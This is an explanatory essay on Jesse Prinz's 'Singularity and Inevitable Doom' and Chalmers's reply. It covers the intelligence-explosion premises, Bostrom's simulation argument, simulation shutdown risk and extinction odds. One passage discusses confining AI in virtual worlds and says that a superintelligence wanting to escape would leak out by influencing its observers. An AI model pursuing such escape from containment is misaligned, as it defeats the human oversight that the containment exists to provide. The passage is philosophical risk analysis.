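# Jesse Prinz's "Singularity and Inevitable Doom" and David Chalmers's Reply

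## What was Prinz replying to?

"Singularity and Inevitable Doom" is Jesse Prinz's short 2012 reply to a fellow philosopher, David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that machines far more intelligent than humans will exist within a few centuries, unless something such as a catastrophe prevents it. Prinz responds with a dilemma. If the argument is sound, such machines probably exist already, we live in a simulation they run, and they are likely to end it. If the argument fails, humanity may die out from ordinary causes (disease, environmental destruction, weapons) before anyone builds such a machine. Prinz concludes that we are doomed either way and closes by asking whether we should care. Neither possibility is the familiar one in which humans build an AI that turns on them.

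Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) took up 59 pages in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. It became a "target article", a paper on which a journal collects commentaries. Uziel Awret, the guest editor, had discussed the idea with Chalmers at a party during a consciousness conference in Tucson. Awret (2012) recounts in *Introduction* that enough commentaries arrived to fill two special issues. Prinz's ten-page commentary appeared in the second, volume 19, numbers 7–8. The same issue included Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which responds to all 26 contributions and has one paragraph on Prinz.

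### The argument for superintelligence

Chalmers uses the word "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level as each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one. The word has other uses too, including for any technological change too fast for anyone to foresee its consequences. Chalmers takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that was better than every human at every intellectual activity would therefore be better at designing machines, and could build a successor better than itself.

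Chalmers wanted a version of this reasoning in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step they reject. He starts with three labels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

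1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist within centuries (with perhaps an extra century or so for the later steps).

A defeater is, roughly, anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to build further intelligent systems.

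Chalmers kept the time scales loose on purpose. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software, so he distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from faster hardware. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Allowing centuries made his conclusion easier to defend, and a superintelligence in 2300 would still matter a great deal.

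Chalmers also stipulates that, for this argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a perfect imitation of a human brain might still lack understanding or a mind. He disagrees with them, but his argument doesn't depend on who is right, because a machine that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life.

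Chalmers's main argument that AI will exist, a claim he calls the equivalence premise, relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system of parts that obey laws, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we do, we will have AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose had both denied that a conventional computer could do what a brain does. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't restrict AI to conventional computers. If brains use some unusual quantum process, as Penrose thinks, engineers could use it too. Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that the brain is not a mechanical system, perhaps because a nonphysical mind acts on it. He sees little evidence for this, but he doesn't regard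 the matter as settled.

Chalmers also argues from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument is weaker than it looks, because intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck. We would still observe the lucky case, since nobody would exist to observe the others. By 2012 Chalmers had come to think that the evolutionary argument could play only a secondary role, because of worries like this one and the complexity of evolutionary history.

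Chalmers calls the step from AI to AI+ the extension premise, and he bases it on extendible methods. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it so that it produces more intelligent ones. Ordinary programming and machine learning are extendible, and so is artificial evolution, in which programs vary and compete. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, and Chalmers notes that better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

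Brain emulation isn't an extendible method either, and this leaves a gap between the two premises. Past some point, making a copy of a human brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. So the method that best supports the claim that AI will exist doesn't by itself support the claim that AI+ will follow. Chalmers sees this problem and answers that emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large groups, would help us find another method that we can extend. That seems plausible to me only as a prediction about research, and the definitions don't guarantee it.

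The step from AI+ to AI++ is the amplification premise, and it carries the explosion itself. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator (human or artificial), and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. One system counts as "significantly" more intelligent than another if the gap is at least δ. Chalmers then reasons by induction:

- If AI+ exists, then AI₁ exists, by definition.
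- For every n above zero, if AIₙ exists then, absent defeaters, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ significantly more intelligent than itself.
- Enough such steps add up to AI++.

After k further steps, the latest system is at least k × δ above AI₁. If a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence, the reasoning has to hold only for those hundred.

The argument depends on the middle claim, which Chalmers supports with what he calls the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. AI₀ was able to design AI₁. Since AI₁ is significantly more intelligent than AI₀, it should be able to design something significantly better than AI₀'s best work, and so significantly better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to AI₂.

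Chalmers says that opponents will do best to attack this thesis. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, those gains level off about 21% above the starting point, far less than the difference between a mouse and a human. The choice of scale matters too, because an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence can fail on a logarithmic version of it. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of what far greater intelligence would be.

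Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that it names a single measurable thing. Suppose that increases in some ability G, such as programming, bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. Suppose also that we can build systems with more G than we have, and that large enough increases in G bring increases in some other ability H that we care about, such as a kind of reasoning. Then, absent defeaters, G will explode, and H will explode with it. Whether a given H does increase with G is a separate question, and Chalmers finds the link easier to believe for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

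### Defeaters

Chalmers assumes that anyone with the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, so defeaters come in two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a shortage of resources or a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously. Motivational defeaters are failures of will. Humans or their successors might lose interest in building more intelligent systems, or decide that a singularity would be bad and prevent the research.

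Chalmers's definition of a defeater doesn't cover everything that could prevent a singularity, so a prediction with such a clause doesn't amount to "there will be superintelligence unless there isn't". If intelligence had a ceiling just above the human level, one of his premises would be false, but there would be no defeater. He admits that the distinction is sometimes unclear. A permanent shortage of resources might count as a circumstance that stops us from using a capacity, or as a reason to say that we never had it.

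Still, the conclusion is conditional on there being no defeaters, so someone who expects a nuclear war next year can accept every premise. The probability of AI++ within centuries is at least the probability that no defeater occurs times the probability of AI++ given that none does. Chalmers argues that the second probability is high. He leaves the first open because he doesn't think that considerations internal to AI can rule defeaters out.

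Both of Prinz's dooms are situational defeaters. Chalmers counts the end of our simulation as a catastrophe in his sense, but denies that Prinz has shown it to be predictable. He is more relaxed about whether ordinary causes will make us extinct ("Perhaps so, perhaps not"), because he claimed only that a singularity will come if no defeater prevents it.

### Virtual worlds and uploads

The rest of the 2010 paper concerns what to do about a singularity, and two of its proposals matter for Prinz. The first is a safety measure. Designers can try to give an AI good values or constrain it from outside, and Chalmers considers developing AI inside a virtual world as an external constraint. Awret describes the aim as a world from which the AI "cannot leak into the real world", so that it could not, for example, pick up a physical weapon.

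But people build an AI to learn something from it. Anyone who watches a simulation gets information from it and may act on that information, so a sufficiently clever inhabitant could influence the outside world through its observers. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He repeats in his reply that the greatest danger comes from simulations that somebody observes. In the first half of Prinz's dilemma, humans live inside such a simulation, and our creators are the ones with reason to worry about leaks.

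The other proposal is that humans could keep a place in a world of superintelligent machines by becoming uploads, minds transferred from brains to computers. Awret lists three routes that Chalmers discusses. Destructive uploading takes the brain apart, for instance by slicing it into sections, and rebuilds its organisation in a computer. Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece with artificial parts that do the same job. Reconstructive uploading tries to recreate a person after death.

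The behavioural definition of intelligence is no longer enough here, because a person considering uploading wants to know whether the upload will be conscious. If consciousness depends on biology, it won't be. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so an upload that preserves the organisation would be conscious. Chalmers thinks that gradual replacement favours the functionalists. If neurons were replaced one at a time while behaviour stayed exactly the same, consciousness would either survive, vanish abruptly at a single neuron, or fade while the person went on sincerely reporting vivid experience. The last two seem hard to believe. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Mogensen notes that by 2010 Chalmers regarded the case against fading as his stronger argument. Mogensen thinks it can be answered without accepting that experience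 would fade.

Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. According to Awret, Chalmers draws a pessimistic argument about survival from destructive uploading and an optimistic one from gradual uploading. The two arguments can't both be right, and Chalmers doesn't claim to know which one is. In practice, he prefers gradual uploading, in which consciousness continues without a break.

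Awret also summarises Prinz in terms of uploading: if we are uploads ourselves, the singularity has already happened, and if we aren't, it will never come. "Upload" is a little loose here, because an upload began as a brain, whereas a simulated person might have existed in a computer from the start. But uploads and simulated people both require that a computer can support a conscious mind. If consciousness needs biology, we can't survive as uploads, and since we are conscious, we can't be purely simulated people either.

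## Why would a coming singularity mean that we are simulated and doomed?

Prinz complains that Chalmers's argument "proves too much". Chalmers wanted to show that superintelligence lies ahead of us. Prinz thinks that anyone who accepts this should also accept that superintelligence already exists, among whoever built our world, and that we probably won't live to produce our own. Prinz makes the case in a section called "Are We Living in a Simulation?". Reconstructed in numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

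1. AI++ is inevitable.
2. The pursuit of AI++ produces many simulated worlds with people in them.
3. So simulated people far outnumber unsimulated people.
4. So we are probably simulated.
5. So the singularity has probably happened already, among the beings who created our simulation.
6. Those beings have reason to destroy us before we reach AI++ and threaten them.
7. So they will probably destroy us before we reach it.

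An argument proves too much if the same reasoning leads to a conclusion its author can't accept. But Chalmers can accept most of the steps in Prinz's argument. Even if a singularity has already happened in some other world, it can still be true that, absent defeaters, one will happen in ours. Only the last two steps challenge his position, because they make it predictable that a defeater will occur.

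Step 1 is also hard to reconcile with step 7. If creators generally stop their simulations before AI++, nearly every civilisation fails to reach it, so AI++ is not inevitable for a typical civilisation. Prinz could restrict step 1 to unsimulated civilisations. But our evidence for step 1 comes from the brains, computers and evolutionary history of our own world, and we would then have to use it to draw conclusions about a world we have never seen. That's reasonable if our creators modelled our world on theirs, but much less so if they made it up.

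### Bostrom's simulation argument

Prinz takes the middle steps from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose own conclusion is weaker. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of these is true:

- Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, meaning roughly technological maturity.
- Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own evolutionary history.
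- We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The simulation argument is the argument for this three-way claim. The simulation hypothesis is only the last item on the list.

Bostrom reasons that if later generations have enormously powerful computers, they could run a great many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. He estimated that simulating every human mental life so far would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so the simulation would need at most a millionth of the operations it performs in one second. With such a computer, even a civilisation with little interest in its past could produce far more simulated histories than there were real ones.

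The formula makes this exact. Suppose that C civilisations arise without anyone simulating them, and that each contains H people on average before the posthuman stage. That makes C × H unsimulated people. Let p be the fraction of these civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, q the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and n the average number that an interested civilisation runs. There are then C × p × q × n simulated histories, with about H people in each. Divide the simulated people by all the people, and both C and H cancel. The fraction F of people who are simulated is:

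F = pqn / (pqn + 1)

Since n could be astronomically large, F is close to one unless p or q is close to zero. Those are the three options. How close to zero is easy to underestimate. Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand reaches maturity, that only one in a thousand of those cares about its ancestors, and that each of these runs a billion simulations. Then pqn is 1,000, and 99.9% of people are simulated. (H cancels only if simulated histories are about as populous as unsimulated ones. If most unsimulated people live in large civilisations that die young, and the simulations copy smaller ones, F comes out lower.)

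Bostrom also assumes that if a fraction F of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no evidence about which group we belong to, we should assign probability F to being simulated. This assumption is fairly mild. The main difficulty is the earlier step of deciding whether F is close to one.

### From three options to one

Bostrom's argument doesn't establish which of its three options is true. *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, on Bostrom's website, states this explicitly and gives the simulation hypothesis only a "substantial probability". The philosopher Teruji Thomas reads Bostrom as giving roughly a one-third chance to the claim that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated people. Harris, in a recent reassessment of the argument, describes its proponents as dividing their confidence about equally among the three options. Prinz needs much more confidence than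 that in one option, so he has to rule out the other two.

Step 1 is supposed to rule out early extinction. Prinz can't use Chalmers's argument for this, because its conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, and extinction is a defeater. Prinz drops Chalmers's qualification when he writes that AI++ is inevitable. He would presumably reply that the other half of the dilemma deals with extinction.

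Step 2 has to rule out posthumans who run few simulations of people like us. Prinz gets more help here from Chalmers, who had proposed developing AI inside a virtual world for safety. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, a 2023 Sentience Institute report by the philosopher Bradford Saad, also notes that running tests in simulation can reduce risks to the outside world. If every civilisation that approaches superintelligence takes this precaution, there will be many virtual worlds. But Prinz needs a very large number of simulations that each contain a planet with billions of conscious people and a fossil record, which is far more than a virtual world with one experimental AI contains.

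Godfrey-Smith (2023), a philosopher of biology, asks why anyone would run many total simulations. Harris defends the view that posthumans don't run them, partly because simulations that contain further simulations would take a lot of resources. If Harris is right, Bostrom's argument gives little support to the hypothesis that we are simulated.

Prinz's two dooms, that we are simulated or that we go extinct early, correspond roughly to two of Bostrom's options. Neither doom follows if civilisations reach superintelligence but aren't interested in making worlds like ours. To show that we are doomed either way, Prinz needs an argument that this outcome is unlikely, and the safety proposal doesn't supply one.

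Step 5 has a gap too. Saad argues that we can't safely assume that superintelligent systems will supersede large-scale research simulations before such simulations become available. If he is right, ordinary scientists might be able to run simulations with people in them. Our creators could then be no more intelligent than we are, and the singularity might not have happened to anyone yet. This would help Prinz with step 6, though, because creators with human-level intelligence would have far more to fear from an AI++ inside their computers than superintelligent creators would.

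All of this also assumes that simulated people are conscious. Bostrom bases this on substrate neutrality, the view that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons, which he calls quite widely accepted in the philosophy of mind. Chalmers defends the view partly on the ground that a perfect simulation of his brain and body would behave exactly as he does. Godfrey-Smith (2025) replies that some of the reasons people give for substrate neutrality, probably including the main one, are not good. That casts doubt on the idea that we are "pure" simulated people, with no biology at all. It leaves open the possibility that we are biological people receiving simulated experiences, as in *The Matrix*. But keeping a brain alive takes more resources than running a program, so n would probably be far smaller, which would weaken step 3.

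### Would our creators stop the simulation?

Suppose Prinz's argument works through step 5, and that for every unsimulated history there are 1,000 simulated ones with the same population. Then 1,000 of every 1,001 people, or 99.9%, are simulated. If the creators stop every simulation before it reaches AI++, 99.9% of people live in histories that will be cut short, and we should expect to be among them.

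Now suppose that the creators watch only 5% of their simulations and stop only those, which is 50 of the 1,001 histories. We are still almost certainly simulated, but our chance of being shut down has dropped to about 5%. So we need a separate reason to move from "simulated" to "doomed", however many simulations there are.

Chalmers objects to this step. He is "not unsympathetic" to Bostrom's argument and doesn't dispute that we might be simulated, but he thinks that most simulations will probably run with nobody watching. People already run simulations this way. Superintelligent beings could be expected to start millions of universe simulations at once, leave them to run "overnight, as it were", and gather statistics when they finish. He adds that these beings may be able to devise mechanisms against leakage, so that unobserved simulations pose little danger to them. If so, he concludes,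 "our future is unthreatened."

This reply is a good answer to the claim that our creators will destroy us out of fear. It is a weaker answer to the claim that our simulation will end, because a scientist with nothing against the inhabitants could still let the run finish, read the statistics in the morning, and erase them all by clearing the memory for the next batch.

How bad this is depends on when the simulation ends. An overnight run could contain billions of simulated years. If the program continues until its stars burn out, the inhabitants lose nothing that they would have had in an unsimulated universe, and Chalmers is right that their future is safe. If it stops at a fixed date, or as soon as the researchers have enough data, it might stop next century. In the example, suppose that half of the 950 unobserved simulations stop before AI++ for reasons like these. Then 525 of the 1,001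 histories end early, and the chance of doom is about 52%. Chalmers's paragraph gives no reason to favour one stopping time over another.

A further problem is that a simulation can be under threat even if nobody observes it. A creator worried about AI++ could write the program to halt whenever the inhabitants come close to building a superintelligence. This would be an attractive way to prevent leakage, since it would let out almost no information, perhaps only the fact that the run had stopped. In that case, the precautions that make unobserved simulations safe for their creators would kill us. Chalmers could answer that there are gentler precautions, such as letting out only a few summary numbers. Superintelligent creators might be content with those, though even a few numbers could let a simulated superintelligence influence whoever reads them.

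One can also doubt that most simulations would be unobserved. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), points out that humans leave some simulations unmonitored because our attention is limited. Beings who can simulate billions of minds could assign one to watch each universe with little extra effort. Alexander uses this to ease the worry that our creators will end the simulation if we find out about it, since he thinks they'd hardly be surprised. The point is less comforting for Chalmers, because much of his reply relies on analogies with present-day computing practice.

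If Prinz is right that somebody will switch us off, this would not refute Chalmers, since a shutdown is one of his defeaters, but it would make his conclusion much less interesting. If 99.9% of civilisations in our position meet a defeater, we learn very little about our own future from knowing what happens without one. Chalmers seems to see this, since he argues that the shutdown isn't predictable when he could simply have replied that his conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters.

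### Other reasons to end a simulation

Prinz's creators act out of fear, but a simulation might also end because it needs too much computing power, a possibility Bostrom raised in 2003. Once simulated people run simulations of their own, the computer running the original simulation has to do the computing for all of them, and even one simulated posthuman civilisation might be too much for it. If so, he wrote, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman, which is about when Prinz expects it to end.

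Thomas quotes a similar argument that Peter Jenkins made in 2006, six years before Prinz's paper. Jenkins thought that simulators would want to avoid "stacking", or simulations inside simulations. They would therefore end each simulation around the time its inhabitants became able to run their own. He put this point at around 2050 and concluded that planning beyond that date was futile.

The philosopher Preston Greene gave the idea its fullest treatment in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. Greene considers whether simulators might end our universe because we develop simulation technology ourselves or because we run physics experiments to test whether we live in a simulation. The first risk again arises because simulations nested inside ours would use more of the simulators' computing power. Alexander, who makes light of the danger from experiments, also thinks the demand for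 computing power is the more serious reason for a shutdown.

These arguments are stronger than Prinz's in one respect. Limits on computing power apply whether or not anyone is observing the simulation, so Chalmers's reply doesn't answer them. But they assume that computing power is scarce for the simulators, which fits a little awkwardly with Bostrom's assumption that the simulators have enough to run vast numbers of simulations. Both can be true, since simulating a posthuman civilisation might take a trillion times as much computing power as simulating a human one, but someone has to argue that they are.

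Nesting brings another danger. Torres (2014), in IEET's *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, argued that if we ran many ancestor simulations, this would be evidence that we live in one ourselves. Simulations can contain simulations, so there could be many levels above us, and when one level ends, everything below it ends too. Suppose there are ten levels above us, each with an independent 1% chance per century of shutting down or destroying itself. Then the chance that at least one ends in a given century is nearly 10%. Torres later called the general idea the "Simulation Doomsday Hypothesis" in Motherboard, in answer to Elon Musk, who had said that we should hope to be in a simulation. But nobody knows how many levels there are, if any, or how likely each is to end. Thomas also rejects the first step, arguing that finding or running many simulations need not raise the odds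 that we are in one.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Yampolskiy (2019) discuss Torres and Greene in a survey of the types of simulation we might be in. They expect simulations of how the first human-level AI came about to be among the most common, because the subject would interest a superintelligence. They think most simulations would end after modelling either a singularity or a catastrophe that prevented one, and they conclude that nearly all the likely types are at risk of ending within a few hundred years.

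This affects Prinz's argument, because creators who want to find out how a singularity goes have to let it happen. AI++ would then arrive in our world with no defeater, as Chalmers predicts, and the simulation would end afterwards. But the creators might care only about the run-up. An online post, *Our Reality*, describes a scenario in which our simulator is a superintelligence with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, and wants to estimate what other superintelligences it will meet. It would concentrate its simulations on the period just before a civilisation builds one, partly because simulating an actual superintelligence could be risky. That is quite close to Prinz's story, in which the inhabitants are dangerous for the same reason they are interesting, so the creators have both safety and budget reasons to stop at the same point.

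### Chalmers's later estimate

In *Reality+* (2022), a book largely about the simulation hypothesis, Chalmers put the chance that we live in a simulation at roughly 25% or more. *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, his later response to critics of the book, argues that we can't rule the hypothesis out. This position is more definite than his polite sympathy of 2012, but well short of the near-certainty that Prinz's steps require.

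Applying the example's two shutdown rates to the 25% figure gives our chance of being shut down: about 25% if creators stop every simulation before AI++, and a little over 1% if they stop only the observed 5%. Neither figure amounts to "doomed", though even 1% would be a lot for the end of the world. Chalmers doesn't find the hypothesis gloomy. He argues that most of our beliefs would still be true in a perfect simulation, and that life there can be roughly as good as life outside one. That seems right about the quality of a simulated life, but it doesn't address Prinz's worry that such a life would be cut short.

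## What if Chalmers's argument fails?

If Chalmers's argument for a singularity fails, there is much less reason to think that we live in a simulation run by a superintelligence, but Prinz thinks we may be doomed anyway. He raises several objections to the argument and says the most serious is that human life may end before the singularity arrives. He also doubts that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion.

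If general intelligence is a confused idea, some of Chalmers's premises are false or have no clear meaning. Extinction, the objection Prinz takes most seriously, is consistent with every premise, because it is a defeater and each premise allows for defeaters. So the argument could be sound even if the singularity never happens.

### General intelligence

Psychologists have disagreed for over a century about whether intelligence is one thing. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) traces the dispute to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 proposed a general factor alongside competencies for particular tasks. In 1938 Louis Thurstone instead proposed seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal fluency, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. The two views may be compatible, since the specific abilities could sit below a general one in a hierarchy, an approach John Carroll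 and others later developed.

To see why this matters for Chalmers, suppose that Thurstone's seven abilities were independent. The chance that one of two randomly chosen people beats the other at all seven would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64. In the other 63 of every 64 pairs, who counts as more intelligent would depend on how much weight we give to each ability. In fact, people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, which is why Spearman proposed a general factor, so clear cases are more common than this. But the same abilities may not go together in a machine.

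Chalmers's first premise, that AI will exist, does not require intelligence to be a single thing, because an accurate emulation of a brain would have whatever abilities the brain has. The later premises are more vulnerable because they compare each system's intelligence with its creator's. If intelligence is several things, there may be no single amount to compare, and a gain in one ability may not improve the ability to design machines.

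In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues against the "linear model", on which we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. If AI is strange rather than linear, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and such failures won't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Nor will a superb IQ score show that it can do much else. This position is milder than Prinz's because it allows a system to have general intelligence and denies only that a single number can measure how much.

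Chalmers sometimes writes as though the linear model were true. He lists mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein in ascending order when answering a different objection. He also tells commentators who think intelligence is more than information-processing that his argument doesn't depend on equating the two. We could equate intelligence with understanding, for example. Emulation would then give us machines with human-level understanding, better methods would increase that understanding, and machines with greater understanding could create others with greater understanding still.

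That is a fair answer to those commentators, but it doesn't help much against Prinz. It replaces one supposedly single quantity with another, and understanding might also come in largely unrelated kinds: someone who understands proteins, for example, may not understand people.

Chalmers's version of the argument without the word "intelligence" allows a better answer. In that version, one particular ability explodes and may bring others with it. If that ability is designing AI systems, it has an advantage over most others, because a brilliant designer who is bad at chemistry can design a system that is good at it, while a brilliant chess player has no similar remedy. This wouldn't work for every ability, since some may require data or experiments that no amount of design skill can replace. Still, Prinz's doubt does more damage to Chalmers's description of the result, a being as far above us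 as we are above mice, than to the prediction that something dramatic would happen.

### Dying out first

According to Chalmers, Prinz names disease, environmental destruction and weapons as causes of extinction. Chalmers doesn't try to show that we'll avoid them, but relies on the qualification "absent defeaters".

This means conceding that a singularity isn't inevitable, though Chalmers never said it was. It also means that his argument alone can't establish how likely a singularity is. Suppose that extinction is the only possible defeater, that its chance of coming first is 14%, and that the chance of a singularity is 90% if extinction doesn't come first. Then the chance of a singularity is 0.86 × 0.9, or about 77%. A reader who puts the chance of extinction coming first at 80% gets 18% from the same argument, and both estimates are consistent with everything Chalmers wrote.

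But Prinz's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that we are doomed if Chalmers is wrong. Perhaps machine intelligence will level off a little above ours, nobody will ever build a superintelligence, and humanity will survive for a very long time. It is hard to deny that humanity may die out before anyone builds a superintelligence, but that possibility doesn't make doom inevitable.

Prinz could say that extinction is eventually certain only by assuming that we never get much better at avoiding it. If the risk stays at 5% per century, humanity has an even chance of dying out within about 1,350 years and a more than 99% chance within 10,000 years. But if the risk starts at 5% and halves every century, the chance that humanity ever dies out from these causes is just under 10%, because the later risks are so small that even infinitely many of them add up to little.

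Prinz's argument also requires human extinction, which is more than Chalmers's defeaters need involve. A nuclear war that killed most people and destroyed the computer industry could prevent a singularity for centuries without ending the species. That would be enough to make Chalmers's qualification matter, but it could help Prinz only indirectly, by lengthening the time in which something else might kill the survivors before a singularity.

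### How long is the wait?

How much we should worry about dying out before we can emulate a brain depends on how long emulation will take. In his reply, Chalmers allowed about three centuries. He thought we would more than likely be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining internal structure and overall architecture, and a third for the body and its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

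If the risk of extinction per century is a constant r, the chance of dying out during a wait of t centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. Here are some results:

| Risk per century | 20-year wait | 100-year wait | 300-year wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 49% |

The percentages in the left-hand column and the 5% used above are illustrative. At 5%, extinction is a serious obstacle to a singularity three centuries away and a minor one to a singularity twenty years away. The risk would have to be about 21% per century for extinction to be as likely as not within three centuries, and about 97% per century for it to be as likely as not within twenty years.

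Nobody knows the real figure. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review from Cambridge, collects experts' judgements of likelihood where they exist, but calls the subject deeply uncertain. Its list of dangers includes AI, but otherwise overlaps heavily with Prinz's: natural cataclysms like those of the distant past, climate change and environmental degradation, and nuclear weapons. A total that includes the risk from AI is too high for our purpose, because we are asking what might kill us before superintelligence exists.

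In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics, and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Those add up to between 3% and 4%, almost all of it from engineered pandemics. Existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, and Ord offers his figures as rough judgements. Given these estimates, 5% seems reasonable, but only as an illustration.

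Two forecasts put human-level AI years or decades away, not centuries. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long given it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that it was still decades away.

Neither is a forecast of AI++, and a careful reader would give some probability to a long wait. Suppose you give equal odds to a wait of twenty years and a wait of three centuries. If the risk of extinction is 5% per century, it is about 1% over the shorter wait and 14% over the longer one. Your chance of extinction before AI++ is the average, between 7% and 8%, and nearly all of it comes from the longer wait.

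The yearly risk could also rise as the singularity approaches, if AI makes it easier for people to design pathogens. But for twenty years to carry as much risk as three centuries, each year would have to be about fifteen times as dangerous. Someone might believe this if they think that engineered pandemics are the main threat and that AI removes most of what now stops people from making them, but Prinz's three causes don't establish it on their own.

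The second half of the dilemma is therefore weaker than it looks on Chalmers's timetable, at least against a reader who accepts a forecast like Legg's or Erdil's. The only problem this creates for Prinz is that the sooner a singularity looks likely, the more his argument depends on the first half, where that likelihood is supposed to show that we are simulated.

### Should we care?

Prinz asks at the end, "Should we care?" and answers, "Perhaps not." He could mean that there's no point in worrying about what we can't change. That would be a reasonable attitude to creators who can switch us off without warning, but a poor one to disease, environmental destruction and weapons. Governments can fund vaccines and sign treaties, and the calculation above shows how much lowering the risk would help.

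If Chalmers's argument fails, that could also mean that extinction wouldn't be so bad. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023), a long history of this question, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls the equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, because nobody is left afterward to miss the future. On further-loss views, the absence of that future is an additional loss, and perhaps the greatest one.

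The standard argument for a further loss comes from Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to say the reverse. His reason was that the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for perhaps a billion years. Someone with the equivalence view can reply that those descendants aren't wronged by never existing, because there is no one to wrong.

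On either view, it is hard to say "perhaps not" about Prinz's ordinary causes. A plague or a nuclear war would be a terrible way to die, so it would be a disaster even on the equivalence view. If a simulation stopped instantly, no one would suffer, but everyone alive would still lose the rest of their life.

The further-loss view implies, less obviously, that it would be worse for an unsimulated humanity, alone in the universe, to die of a plague than for a simulated humanity's creators to switch it off. If we are simulated, at least one other civilisation exists, and a very advanced one, so the end of our world wouldn't be the end of intelligent life or of everything it might achieve. It might be if we are unsimulated and alone.

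## How does Prinz's paper compare with the other responses?

Prinz's paper was part of a symposium that grew out of Chalmers's plenary talk on the singularity at the 2010 Tucson conference. Awret and Chalmers wanted responses from philosophers, AI researchers, cognitive scientists, biologists, futurists and science fiction writers. Chalmers thought academics had neglected the subject, and that most discussion of it had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops. The symposium's two special issues carried thirteen commentaries each.

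The 26 papers had 28 authors. Chalmers counts nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. The others were two writers, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (a private organisation that studied the subject), and one person each from cultural studies, cybernetics, economics, mathematics, neuroscience, physics, psychiatry and psychology.

Chalmers also roughly sorts the papers by their attitude to the singularity. About four endorse the claim that it is likely, about eleven lean that way or discuss it sympathetically, three are mildly sceptical, and about seven are thoroughly sceptical. The remaining paper, by the philosopher Richard Brown, is about consciousness. On this sorting, six of the eight AI researchers and five of the nine philosophers were at least sympathetic, but three AI researchers fully endorsed the claim and no philosopher did. The contributors were all willing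 to write about the topic, so these numbers are weak evidence about either profession.

Chalmers counts Prinz as one of the three mild sceptics, even though Prinz thinks we are doomed, because he sorts people by whether they expect a singularity. Prinz never quite denies that one will happen. He accepts the argument for the sake of a reductio, to show that it leads to an unacceptable conclusion.

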